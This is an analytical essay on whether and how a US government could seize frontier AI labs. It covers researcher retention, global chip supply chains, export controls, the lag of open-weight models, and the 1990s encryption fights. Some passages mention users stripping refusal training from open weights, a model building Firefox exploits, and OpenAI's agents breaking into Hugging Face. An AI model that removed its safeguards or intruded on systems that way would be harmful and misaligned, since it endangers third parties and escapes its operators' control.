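NASA has a similar arrangement with the California Institute of Technology, which manages the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists proposes such a centre for AI at the Commerce Department because the centre could recruit from the same pool as industry. It would mainly test models.

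An agency could go further and make an existing lab the operator. OpenAI, for example, would keep its managers and employees, while the Pentagon would own the data centre and the results and decide what the lab trained. This would be a takeover under the definition used here, but the agency wouldn't need to employ anyone who could train a model. Cowen's point that the government can't build advanced software is therefore a weak argument against this arrangement. It also resembles the outcomes that Anderson-Samways and Delaney's participants thought most likely if the state did lead a project.

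A salary of $646,000 is generous by federal standards, but people at the frontier labs also own shares that may make them very rich, and a non-commercial laboratory could not offer these. The Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-sponsored centre at Carnegie Mellon University, spends about $130 million a year on a staff of roughly 700, or $186,000 a head including overheads. It recruits from the same pool as industry while paying far less than frontier labs do. Recent centres of this kind have also taken about 18 months to set up, though that would matter less if the staff were already in place.

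The sponsor also has to know enough to give sensible instructions. The experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists think the best sponsors set a laboratory's goals and let it decide how to meet them. The Energy Department tightened its oversight after concerns about its management, and people then worried about micromanagement. Federal rules require an agency to show that it can evaluate a centre's work before sponsoring it. A few dozen good people could probably do that, and CAISI may have had nearly that many before its troubles in 2026.

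Outside firms can supply some of the expertise the agencies lack. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that provides data and tests for AI developers, published a benchmark for chemical risks developed in partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Agencies routinely buy technical advice this way. In frontier AI, however, the people best able to advise on one lab's work are usually at another lab and have reasons to want officials to think badly of their competitor.

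### Whether the researchers would leave

If an agency keeps the lab's staff, the sceptics' case depends on how those people react. In jhallard's scenario, most of them stay, but they stop working late, write cautious memos to protect themselves, and take twice as long to deliver what the government has ordered. Then three or four important researchers leave within a month, and managers spend their time reorganising teams around the gaps. Many core researchers are already worth tens of millions of dollars, so higher pay might not keep them. Meta's experience suggests that money can't easily replace them either. It hired top researchers from its rivals on enormous pay packages, but in early 2026 jhallard judged that it had still not regained a place beside the leading labs.

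The best evidence that staff can defeat a change of control comes from OpenAI. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. He was back within five days. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse, but only about a dozen people are known to have resigned. Signing a letter is much easier than giving up a job, and the threat at OpenAI was so convincing because Microsoft had offered jobs to all the staff.

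Whether researchers would leave depends a lot on where else they could work. If an agency took over Anthropic alone, its researchers could move to OpenAI or Google within a week, since California doesn't enforce agreements not to join a competitor. If the state merged all the leading labs, as Aschenbrenner expects, their alternatives would be start-ups without enough chips, foreign employers or early retirement. Many would probably stay, and some would want to, because the project would have the most computing power and the most interesting work. Cowen's argument is therefore quite strong against the seizure of one uncooperative lab but weaker against a national project.

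Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who left an Energy Department centre for Microsoft, thinks agencies should plan for constant turnover, as the department already does with short research posts attached to its large machines. He also thinks the government has missed its chance to lead in AI, partly because companies can make or lose fortunes over a delay of a few months, while a public laboratory can tolerate one. An agency that took over a lab would have to keep up its pace without the commercial pressure behind it.

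### When the models do the research

All of this assumes that frontier research needs irreplaceable people. The labs are working hard to change that, which jhallard considers the main weakness in the argument that coercion would destroy a lab. Government pressure would break a lab that depends on 200 researchers, but a lab where 15 executives oversee largely automated research is much closer to a defence contractor, and officials have decades of practice in handling those. jhallard therefore thinks the most likely long-run outcome is "nationalization by patience", in which the government waits until the staff no longer matter much.

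Nobody knows how much of researchers' work AI models will take over. The models that beat Zero Energy worked much like junior researchers, but they had a clear objective and could tell when they had reached it. Deciding which of many expensive experiments should get next month's chips is a vaguer task, and jhallard thinks the last 50 people at a lab might keep their power indefinitely.

The timing Aschenbrenner predicts for a takeover weakens the staffing argument against it. He expects officials to act when AI starts to speed up AI research, because that is when a lead becomes decisive. At that point, the threat of a walkout would also begin to lose its force, and progress would depend more on computing power, which the state can requisition. Automation would ease the clearance problem too, because fewer people would need clearances.

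Automating research would make researchers easier to replace, but those who left could use a rival's models to rebuild their work, which would make losing them more dangerous. The AI models that replaced them would also keep the behaviour their makers had trained into them. In jhallard's scenario, the Pentagon gets the newest Claude and finds that it refuses some military and surveillance work. Only the lab's own researchers understand that training well enough to change it without damaging the rest of the model, and the Pentagon has just antagonised them.

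## What a government can capture when the supply chain is global

An agency that took over a lab and kept its researchers would still need chips, and no country makes frontier AI chips on its own. Sceptics argue that the US government could seize a lab without controlling what it depends on, and that foreign suppliers, hosts and allies could make the seizure expensive. They are right that the chips come from abroad, but it is less clear that this affects who can run the lab.

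### From design to data centre

Producing a processor for Nvidia's GB300, a recent AI system, depends on companies in at least four countries. The fabrication shares below are for the second quarter of 2026, and the other shares are rounded estimates for 2025.

| Step | Main location | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | United States | Nvidia designs well over half of the world's AI computing power. Google and Amazon design most of the rest, mainly for their own data centres. |
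| Lithography machines, which print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | Netherlands | ASML is the only maker. |
| Fabrication | Taiwan | TSMC has 72.5% of contract chipmaking, Samsung 5.9%, China's SMIC 5.4%, Taiwan's UMC 3.9% and the American company GlobalFoundries 3.2%. |
| High-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that feed data to the processor | South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung make about four-fifths, and the American company Micron makes the rest. |
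| Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory | Taiwan | TSMC does most of it. |
| Server assembly | Taiwan, Mexico and the United States | Taiwanese companies build most AI servers. Foxconn alone claims about 40%. |
| Installation | United States | American sites held about three-quarters of the computing power in Epoch AI's sample of AI supercomputers. |

The fabrication figures come from TrendForce, a market research firm in Taipei. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reported TSMC's share, and The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) lists its competitors' shares. The figures cover all chips, including simple ones for cars and fridges, so they understate TSMC's share of AI chip production. TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI processors. GlobalFoundries stopped pursuing the most advanced processes in 2018.

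Two administrations have tried to bring chip fabrication to the United States. TSMC's first Arizona factory began volume production in late 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026), and the Biden administration supported the site with up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans. TSMC is installing equipment in a second factory, which should start mass production in the third quarter of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday*. Equipment for a third should start arriving in September 2027, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). On 4 December 2026 Trump broke ground on the site's fifth phase. At the event, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, raised the company's planned American investment by $100 billion to $365 billion, according to Hindustan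 Times' *Trump touts his tariffs at TSMC Arizona expansion*.

Most of that money is promised for later years, and the first factory took more than four years from announcement to volume production. The finished wafers also still have to leave the country. Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, reported in July that the first GB300 processors from Arizona had to fly to Taiwan for packaging. A chip that TSMC makes in Phoenix for a data centre in Texas therefore crosses the Pacific twice.

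### Whether a seized lab would lose its supplies

No lab controls this supply chain today. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from cloud companies, which buy chips from Nvidia or design their own. The chip designers book manufacturing capacity at TSMC. An agency that took over Anthropic would inherit the same contracts, and would lose its supplies only if a company or government along the chain refused to deal with the new management.

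Foreign suppliers would have little reason to cut off supplies if the US government took over a frontier lab. TSMC sells to Nvidia and Apple, not to the labs, so a change of control at Anthropic would not change TSMC's customers. Taiwan also depends on American military support against China.

The Manhattan Project had complete control of its laboratories but still imported its most important raw material. Most of its uranium came from a mine in the Belgian Congo, and Canada supplied some of the rest. The US government bought the Congolese ore without owning the mine, and in 1944 it joined Britain in an agreement with Belgium that gave the two countries first claim on future output.

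Unlike uranium ore, chips go out of date, so a state AI project that received no new ones would fall behind any rival that did. Foreign suppliers could therefore, in principle, hurt such a project more than a mine owner could have hurt the Manhattan Project. But chipmakers that boycotted only the United States would lose most of their best customers. A war over Taiwan is a more plausible cause of a cutoff, and it would hurt private labs just as much.

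Because frontier AI depends on chip factories abroad, no agency could promise Congress an all-American AI project this decade, or guarantee that the project would keep growing through a war in Asia. But this dependence is a weak argument against the government taking control of a lab, because the lab would rely on the same factories if its current managers stayed in charge.

### Data centres, investors and customers abroad

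Foreigners also host some of the computing power, own some of the shares and cover some of the costs. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced a partnership with the United Arab Emirates that included a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Egan (2025) says in *Global Compute and National Security*, a CNAS report, that the United States was to enable the import of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The finished campus would draw about two-thirds as much power as the national project that Berg and Ho imagined.

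The Emirati government could bar a lab under Pentagon control from using a campus in the Emirates, or could seize the machines there. Either move would hurt a lab that depended on the campus, but a US takeover would still secure the much larger stock of chips on American soil. The Emirates would also lose, because they rely on the United States for replacement chips. Egan recommends keeping most of the computing power in the United States, with the largest training runs there and in its closest allies, and less powerful systems going to other partners.

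Foreign investors have less power to withdraw than sceptics sometimes suggest. Japan's SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX have invested in OpenAI, and TSMC was among the private buyers of Anthropic's shares. They can sell their shares, which lowers the price, but they can't take back money that the lab has already spent. They can also refuse to invest more, which matters to a lab that is still raising tens of billions of dollars, and a government that took control would have to replace that money.

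Customers can leave more easily. Anthropic said in 2025 that nearly 80% of its consumer usage came from outside the United States. That figure doesn't measure revenue, and businesses pay more than consumers, but a European bank or ministry might well stop sending confidential documents to a model under the NSA's direction.

Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures are a partial precedent for how foreign customers might react to a takeover. They revealed how the NSA collected data from American internet companies, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud providers could lose up to $35 billion in foreign sales over three years. Some customers left, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google went on to take about 70% of the European cloud market. Foreign customers seem to tolerate a lot if the American product is better. An open takeover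 would test that tolerance more than surveillance did, because the agency would decide what the product was and who could have it.

### Whether allies would resist

The best evidence that allies can change American policy is what happened to the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration issued the rule in its last days, in January 2025. It would have divided the world into tiers, required licences for advanced chips worldwide and capped the computing power that most countries could import. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is hard to say how much the allies influenced this decision, because Nvidia also opposed the rule and Trump was already reversing much of Biden's AI policy.

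But the allies were defending their own access to chips. Nobody knows whether the Dutch or South Korean governments would risk a dispute with Washington over who runs OpenAI. They might even prefer that the American government run it, since they can negotiate with a government but not with a chief executive.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge imagines that Washington starts a national AI project and insists on excluding its allies. The allies could then withhold their resources and start their own project, combining the chip industries of the Netherlands and East Asia, researchers from Britain and Canada, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. At the time, the European Commission was reportedly considering proposals to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, which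 Belfield thinks could form the core of the allied project.

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet now spend about that much in two months. Belfield also doubts the plan. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for protection against China, and he doubts that they could defend themselves or that Britain and France would protect them instead. He calls the project very much a second-best option for the allies, useful mainly as a threat that might persuade Washington to include them.

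Slower forms of resistance are more likely. Egan warns that overusing restrictions could alienate allies and encourage alternative supply chains, and reports that even close partners have begun to call for computing power from outside the United States. Such chains take a long time to build. China has put close to $100 billion into its main state chip fund, yet SMIC, its largest contract chipmaker, still has about a thirteenth of TSMC's sales. Allies could build data centres much sooner, but they would mostly fill them with American-designed chips.

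### How American law reaches chips made abroad

The narrow supply chain also gives Washington power over companies that it doesn't own. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the items on the international control list for nuclear technology, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The main legal tool is the foreign direct product rule. Faegre Drinker (2024) sets out the principle, which brings some goods under US export rules even though nobody made them in America. It works roughly like this:

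1. Export rules cover certain American technology, including the software that engineers use to design chips and the equipment that factories use to make them.
2. If a foreign factory makes a chip with that software or equipment, the chip itself can fall under the same rules.
3. The factory then needs a US licence to send the chip to a restricted buyer or country.
4. If it ships without one, it risks fines and the loss of American parts, software and maintenance.

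Every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so US export controls can reach almost every advanced chip. In May 2020 the Commerce Department used this leverage to restrict the production of chips designed by the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that made them in Taiwan, stopped supplying Huawei that September. In December 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security added similar rules for chipmaking equipment, along with controls on high-bandwidth memory that mostly affected South Korean suppliers. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands from some of the equipment rules because they had their own controls, which suggests that even strong leverage works better with an ally's agreement.

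The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It deals with a gap that Chinese companies had found in the earlier controls. They couldn't buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips while Chinese demand fell. The new text, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes these main changes:

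- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than a thousandth of the cluster that Aschenbrenner projected for 2026.
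- The requirement also covers chips already installed abroad. If a data centre starts serving such a customer later, its owner or operator must get authorisation. Those that already serve one have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as monthly reports.
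- Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system.
- The bureau formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), advanced chips going to the Emirates now need a licence unless only preapproved entities take part in the transaction. The Emirates therefore depend on continuing American permission to fill the campus they host with chips. The rule also hurts companies in some friendly countries. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli chip designers can't qualify for the "authorized" status that makes it easier to have advanced chips made at foreign factories, so those without prior approval face immediate disruption.

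The Commerce Department may have exceeded its legal authority by restricting remote access to advanced AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to advise that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. The department had also supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A court could reasonably ask why it no longer thinks so. But a foreign data centre that wants next year's chips has a good reason to comply without waiting for a ruling.

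The rule's origin is unusual too. According to the department's own announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council ordered and wrote the rule. The council is the White House body that coordinates defence, intelligence and foreign policy. Security officials can evidently direct powers that formally belong to a civilian department, so the name on a rule does not reliably show who controls it.

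None of this lets an official tell a lab in San Francisco what to train. The chip rules apply to foreign buyers and foreign sites, and a lab can still install Nvidia's chips in Texas without an export licence. (The June order against Fable 5 applied export controls to a model, not to chips.) But the chip rules do make it harder for a lab to escape. A lab that moved to London to avoid a takeover would still need American-designed chips, and the new rule lets the commerce secretary add countries to the licence list after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Threatening to leave is therefore much less useful to a lab than to an ordinary software company.

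### An allied project

Belfield accepts that the United States depends on other countries, but his main proposal would still put frontier AI under central control. He calls it a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" and compares it to the F-35 fighter programme. The United States led that programme, Lockheed Martin was the main contractor, and allies paid a share in return for access and work. The partners he has in mind include Britain, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

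The project would start with a pilot. The partners would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, because other buyers would already have bought the current one, and train a frontier model on them. If that went well, they would pay for a larger cluster every year or two. Finally, they would bring in the remaining private and national projects. They wouldn't need to ban anyone from training a frontier model, because chip companies could sell their best products first, and eventually only, to the partnership.

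Belfield thinks nationalisation is very unlikely, for much the same reasons as the sceptics. Yet his plan would put the clusters in the United States, where the national-security community would run their physical, computer and personnel security. The US government would probably make the final decisions after consulting the other participants. Whether this amounts to a takeover depends on which department decides what to train. The companies would keep their shareholders and profits, but they could lose the power to decide what to train at the frontier.

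There are clear reasons to doubt that an allied project will happen. Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven criteria and ranks the allied project first on five, including safety and legitimacy. But he ranks it last on feasibility, where private projects come first. An administration that threatens its partners with import restrictions also seems unlikely to invite them into a consortium. Even a willing government would have to wait for chips, since AI demand was already filling TSMC's most advanced production lines, according to TrendForce.

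Concentrating chip sales would not require the allies' cooperation, however. Nvidia is an American company, so a president could try to use the Defense Production Act to reserve its best chips for a favoured project. The other labs would still belong to their shareholders, and the chips would still come from Taiwan, but a lab the government disliked might have to wait a year for them.

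## What a government gains from capture when models can be downloaded

A government can ration chips because they are scarce, but it can't ration weights that a lab has already published. Sceptics build an argument on this:

1. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose makers keep the weights private, by a matter of months.
2. An agency that seized the leading labs would therefore hold something its rivals lacked for only about that long.
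3. It couldn't lengthen the lead by suppressing the open models, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.
4. A few months' lead isn't worth the money, talent and goodwill that a takeover would cost.

Several organisations now measure how far downloadable models lag behind the frontier, so sceptics can cite real figures. Whether a lead of a few months would justify a takeover is a matter of judgement, and the sceptics' argument is much weaker on that question.

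### How far behind the open models are

Most of the leading open-weight models in late 2026 come from China: Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai and V4 Pro from DeepSeek. The main American one is Ergo, which Amazon published on 2 December. Amazon says Ergo beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on a private set of tasks from its own businesses (Mediasat, *Amazon releases Ergo, an AI model companies can run on their own*, 2026). GPT-5.5 came out in April, so on that test Ergo is at most about seven months behind OpenAI.

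Epoch AI estimates the lag between open and closed models with an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in an earlier estimate that covered 2023 to October 2025. The test is generous to open models, which pass if they come out ahead in as few as 5% of simulated re-scorings. If the open model had needed the higher score to pass, the average would have been six months.

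CAISI compares models using a method from exam scoring. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes the model's chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then estimates the abilities from the actual results and checks when American models reached the same ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 800 points on the resulting scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With that gap, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving. CAISI put DeepSeek about eight months behind American models.

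DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months. CAISI is part of a government that wants American labs to lead, but its figure seems more reliable. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, and some were unpublished, so developers couldn't train on them.

Britain's AISI tested only cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks and simulated networks, including one called "The Last Ones". CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the same Chinese model more broadly. The table uses CAISI's combined scores and AISI's cyber results.

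| Open model | What the test covered | Closed model at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Five fields combined | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Several fields combined | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
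| GLM-5.2 | Long attack on a simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

AISI had found that open models lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months in cyber skills through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But it warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. So far they do not seem to have matched it quickly. A summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber skills in October 2026.

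Kimi K3 shows how much the gap between downloadable models and the best American ones depends on the skill. When Moonshot announced it in July, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages and other user interfaces, in a ranking based on users' votes. Until then, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American officials had taken comfort in a Chinese lag of six to twelve months. A week after the announcement, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint test of the model's cyber skills. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 in "The Last Ones" on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. AISI had recorded about 17 steps for Claude Opus 4.6, a model five months older. In a second test, which involved turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's code into attacks, the best models gained full control of the program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi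 K3 in none.

Most of the known biases make open models' lag look too short. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their makers train harder for the public ones, and that closed labs sometimes hold back their best work. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it adds that some private tests may underrate open models, because testers who use outside hosting companies may get a degraded version. A lag of four to eight months seems a fair estimate.

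### What lags of four and seven months mean

Suppose that the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, doubles every four months. If an open model is L months behind, the best closed model can handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

2^(L/4)

If the length of job that AI models can finish doubles every four months, the best closed model can finish jobs twice as long as an open model four months behind can, and 2^1.75, or about 3.4, times as long as one seven months behind can. When the closed model can finish a 16-hour job, the first open model can finish an 8-hour job and the second a job of just under 5 hours. A year later, the closed model can finish a 128-hour job, and the open models 64-hour and 38-hour jobs. The ratios stay the same, but the differences in hours are eight times as large.

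The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Open and closed models improve at the same steady rate.
- The lag in task length equals the lag in benchmark scores. AISI found a longer lag on the long network attack than on short tasks, so this probably flatters the open models.
- Task length is a fair measure of usefulness. A person who splits a 16-hour job into three parts may get all of it out of the weaker model.
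- A lab goes on improving at the same pace after an agency takes it over.

The last assumption matters most. In jhallard's account of a coerced lab, the staff take twice as long to deliver. If a takeover raised the labs' doubling time from four months to eight while open models kept doubling every four, the labs' lead would shrink by an eighth of a doubling each month. A four-month lead, which is one doubling, would disappear after eight months, and a seven-month lead after fourteen.

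Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation with slower growth. It uses data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks models can complete, and finds that closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. With a lag of 4.4 months, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones. Mozilla also estimates that open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months, in which case they would catch up within about eleven months. That extrapolation is doubtful because Epoch AI's overall estimate of the lag has grown. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has also campaigned for open software since it was founded.

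### The encryption disputes of the 1990s

The closest precedent is the NSA's attempt to control strong encryption. For most of the Cold War, governments had the best codes, and the NSA relied on other people using codes it could break. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. By the early 1990s, companies could sell encryption that nobody could break. The NSA wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and the FBI wanted its domestic wiretaps to keep working.

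In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for telephones. It encrypted calls well but left the government a way in, a scheme known as key escrow:

1. Each chip contained its own permanent key. The government kept a copy in two halves, one at NIST and one at the Treasury.
2. The two telephones agreed on a temporary key for each call.
3. The chip sent that temporary key along with the call, locked with the chip's permanent key.
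4. Investigators with legal authorisation could collect both halves, unlock the temporary key and listen.

Using the chip was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside the government bought it. Foreign customers had no reason to want a telephone whose keys the US government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that the chip checked the locked key with a code of only 16 bits. A user could try random values until one passed and then make calls that the government couldn't unlock. Finding a value that passed took less than an hour.

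The other tool was export law, which classed strong encryption as a munition. In practice, companies could sell encryption software abroad freely only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. In August 1995 a French student broke a message that the Netscape browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. It took him eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers.

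Published code made these rules nearly unenforceable. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. The State Department let people export a textbook on cryptography by Bruce Schneier but refused to let them export a disk containing the same code. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of Zimmermann's program and rebuilt it legally. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but in January 2000 the administration gave up most of the controls.

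The agencies lost control over who had the mathematics of encryption, but they kept some control over the few companies that most people's messages passed through. Export rules kept strong encryption out of the international versions of ordinary browsers for most of the 1990s, although determined users could easily get it. Exporters still have to submit some products for review. A 1994 law made telephone companies build wiretapping into their networks. The Snowden documents later revealed that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on efforts that included influencing the design of commercial security products.

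### Where the comparison fails

Phil Zimmermann wrote the encryption program PGP largely by himself, and it ran on a home computer. Training a frontier model takes scarce chips, so a government that controls chips has leverage over AI that the NSA never had over encryption.

That hold is weaker over models a few months behind. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train, less than half of its estimate for GPT-4. An H100 can do nearly 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the calculation is:

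9.7 × 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ≈ 2.4 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 2,800 chips for 100 days

This leaves out the experiments before the final run, which can take much more computing power. But the cloud companies own millions of chips, and 2,800 chips is only about four times the threshold in the November export rule. Chip controls can slow the followers, but it would be hard to cut off their supply completely.

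A more serious difference is that good encryption stays good. A cipher that was unbreakable in 1995 may still be unbreakable, so it only had to be published once, and the NSA would have gained little by controlling the next one. A model published today will be out of date within a year, so an agency that controls the next frontier model has something valuable, at least for a while.

Open models may also depend on closed ones. A developer can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation, and OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this with its models. All the estimates of the lag come from a period when anyone could pay to use the best closed models. If an agency seized those labs and ended public access, developers of open models could no longer train on the closed models' answers, and the lag could grow. Nobody knows by how much,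 but it could be enough to make the sceptics' figures unreliable.

### What a lead of months is worth to an agency

A lead of four to seven months may be what a security agency wants. Intelligence services are used to temporary advantages, since undisclosed software flaws are useful only until somebody fixes them. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get similar models. If the same lag applies to the models that beat Zero Energy, an equally strong open model could be available by about mid-2027.

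Epoch AI tested how quickly such advantages can turn into attacks, and reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Such attacks work only until users get the update, usually days or weeks later, so a lead of several months is long by comparison. Anyone who agrees with Aschenbrenner that AI will soon improve itself would value those months even more.

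An agency doesn't need to run a lab to get a head start, though. The June executive order already invites labs to give the government 30 days of early access, and Anthropic has engineers at the NSA. A takeover would make the government's access exclusive, whereas now a foreign government can often use the best American model by opening an account. But officials can also restrict access by order, as they did with Fable 5. The value of a few months' head start therefore seems a better argument for authority over releases than for directing a lab.

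### Running a model takes chips too

Defenders of capture can also reply that a group with a model's weights may still lack the chips to use it at scale. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill about 1.1 terabytes, so a single copy needs at least 14 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. That many chips cost several hundred thousand dollars. A criminal gang could rent them by the hour, but it couldn't run ten thousand copies.

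Moonshot has already run into this limit. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies host the model. That extends Moonshot's reach, but it also makes much of the world's use of Kimi depend on data centres that Washington can influence.

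How well this reply works depends on the task. Automating a research programme takes an enormous number of copies of a model, so whoever owns the most chips would keep a large advantage even if everyone had the same model. But a single attack needs very little computing power. AISI estimates that one long run against its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed Claude models of similar ability. An agency that worries mostly about attackers would therefore gain little from having more chips.

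### Whether dangerous open models invite control

Open models might frighten officials into wanting a takeover, though sceptics assume that such models make one pointless. The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly and the belief that secrecy had kept the weapon safe. President Truman still saw a purpose in state control, and five months later he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

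Officials have reasons to fear downloadable models. AISI notes that users who have the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and that the developer can't monitor or ban those users. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 could help develop attack code without such tampering, because their safeguards allowed it. In an interview reported by Asianet Newsable, Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force warned that open models released into the "digital atmosphere" can serve "nefarious" purposes.

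But open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to defend it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted in the article replied that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

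Even a badly frightened government would gain little protection against GLM-5.3 by seizing OpenAI. Seizure would let it use OpenAI's best model for defence, but it could probably get that through contracts. Acting against the publishing and hosting of open models would be a more direct response, and that involves different companies.

### Restricting release at home

The state could stop American companies from publishing weights. Amazon has large federal contracts and probably wouldn't ignore a firm request. Closed labs might welcome a ban, since open models undercut their prices. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, has said that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism".

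Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban on open models during the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework does not appear to cover open models yet. Z.ai itself decided to delay the release of GLM-5.3's weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it held them back for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model.

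The Biden administration's January 2025 export control on model weights exempted any weights that a developer had published. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, because officials recognised that restricting them would achieve little. Under such a rule, each strong open release reduces what the government can usefully control.

A new ban would probably end up in court, as the encryption rules of the 1990s did. It is far from clear that judges would treat model weights as speech, because weights are billions of numbers that no person can read. If the ban survived, it would most likely work as those rules did, with banks, hospitals and software companies giving up the forbidden models while attackers downloaded them elsewhere.

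### Pushing users towards Chinese models

The Cairo Review expects customers to respond to American intervention by turning to open models, particularly Chinese ones, and a seizure would be the extreme case of such intervention. A European company that had built its products on Claude would have to consider whether the Pentagon might withdraw it, a risk the company would avoid by running a copy of GLM-5.3 on its own servers.

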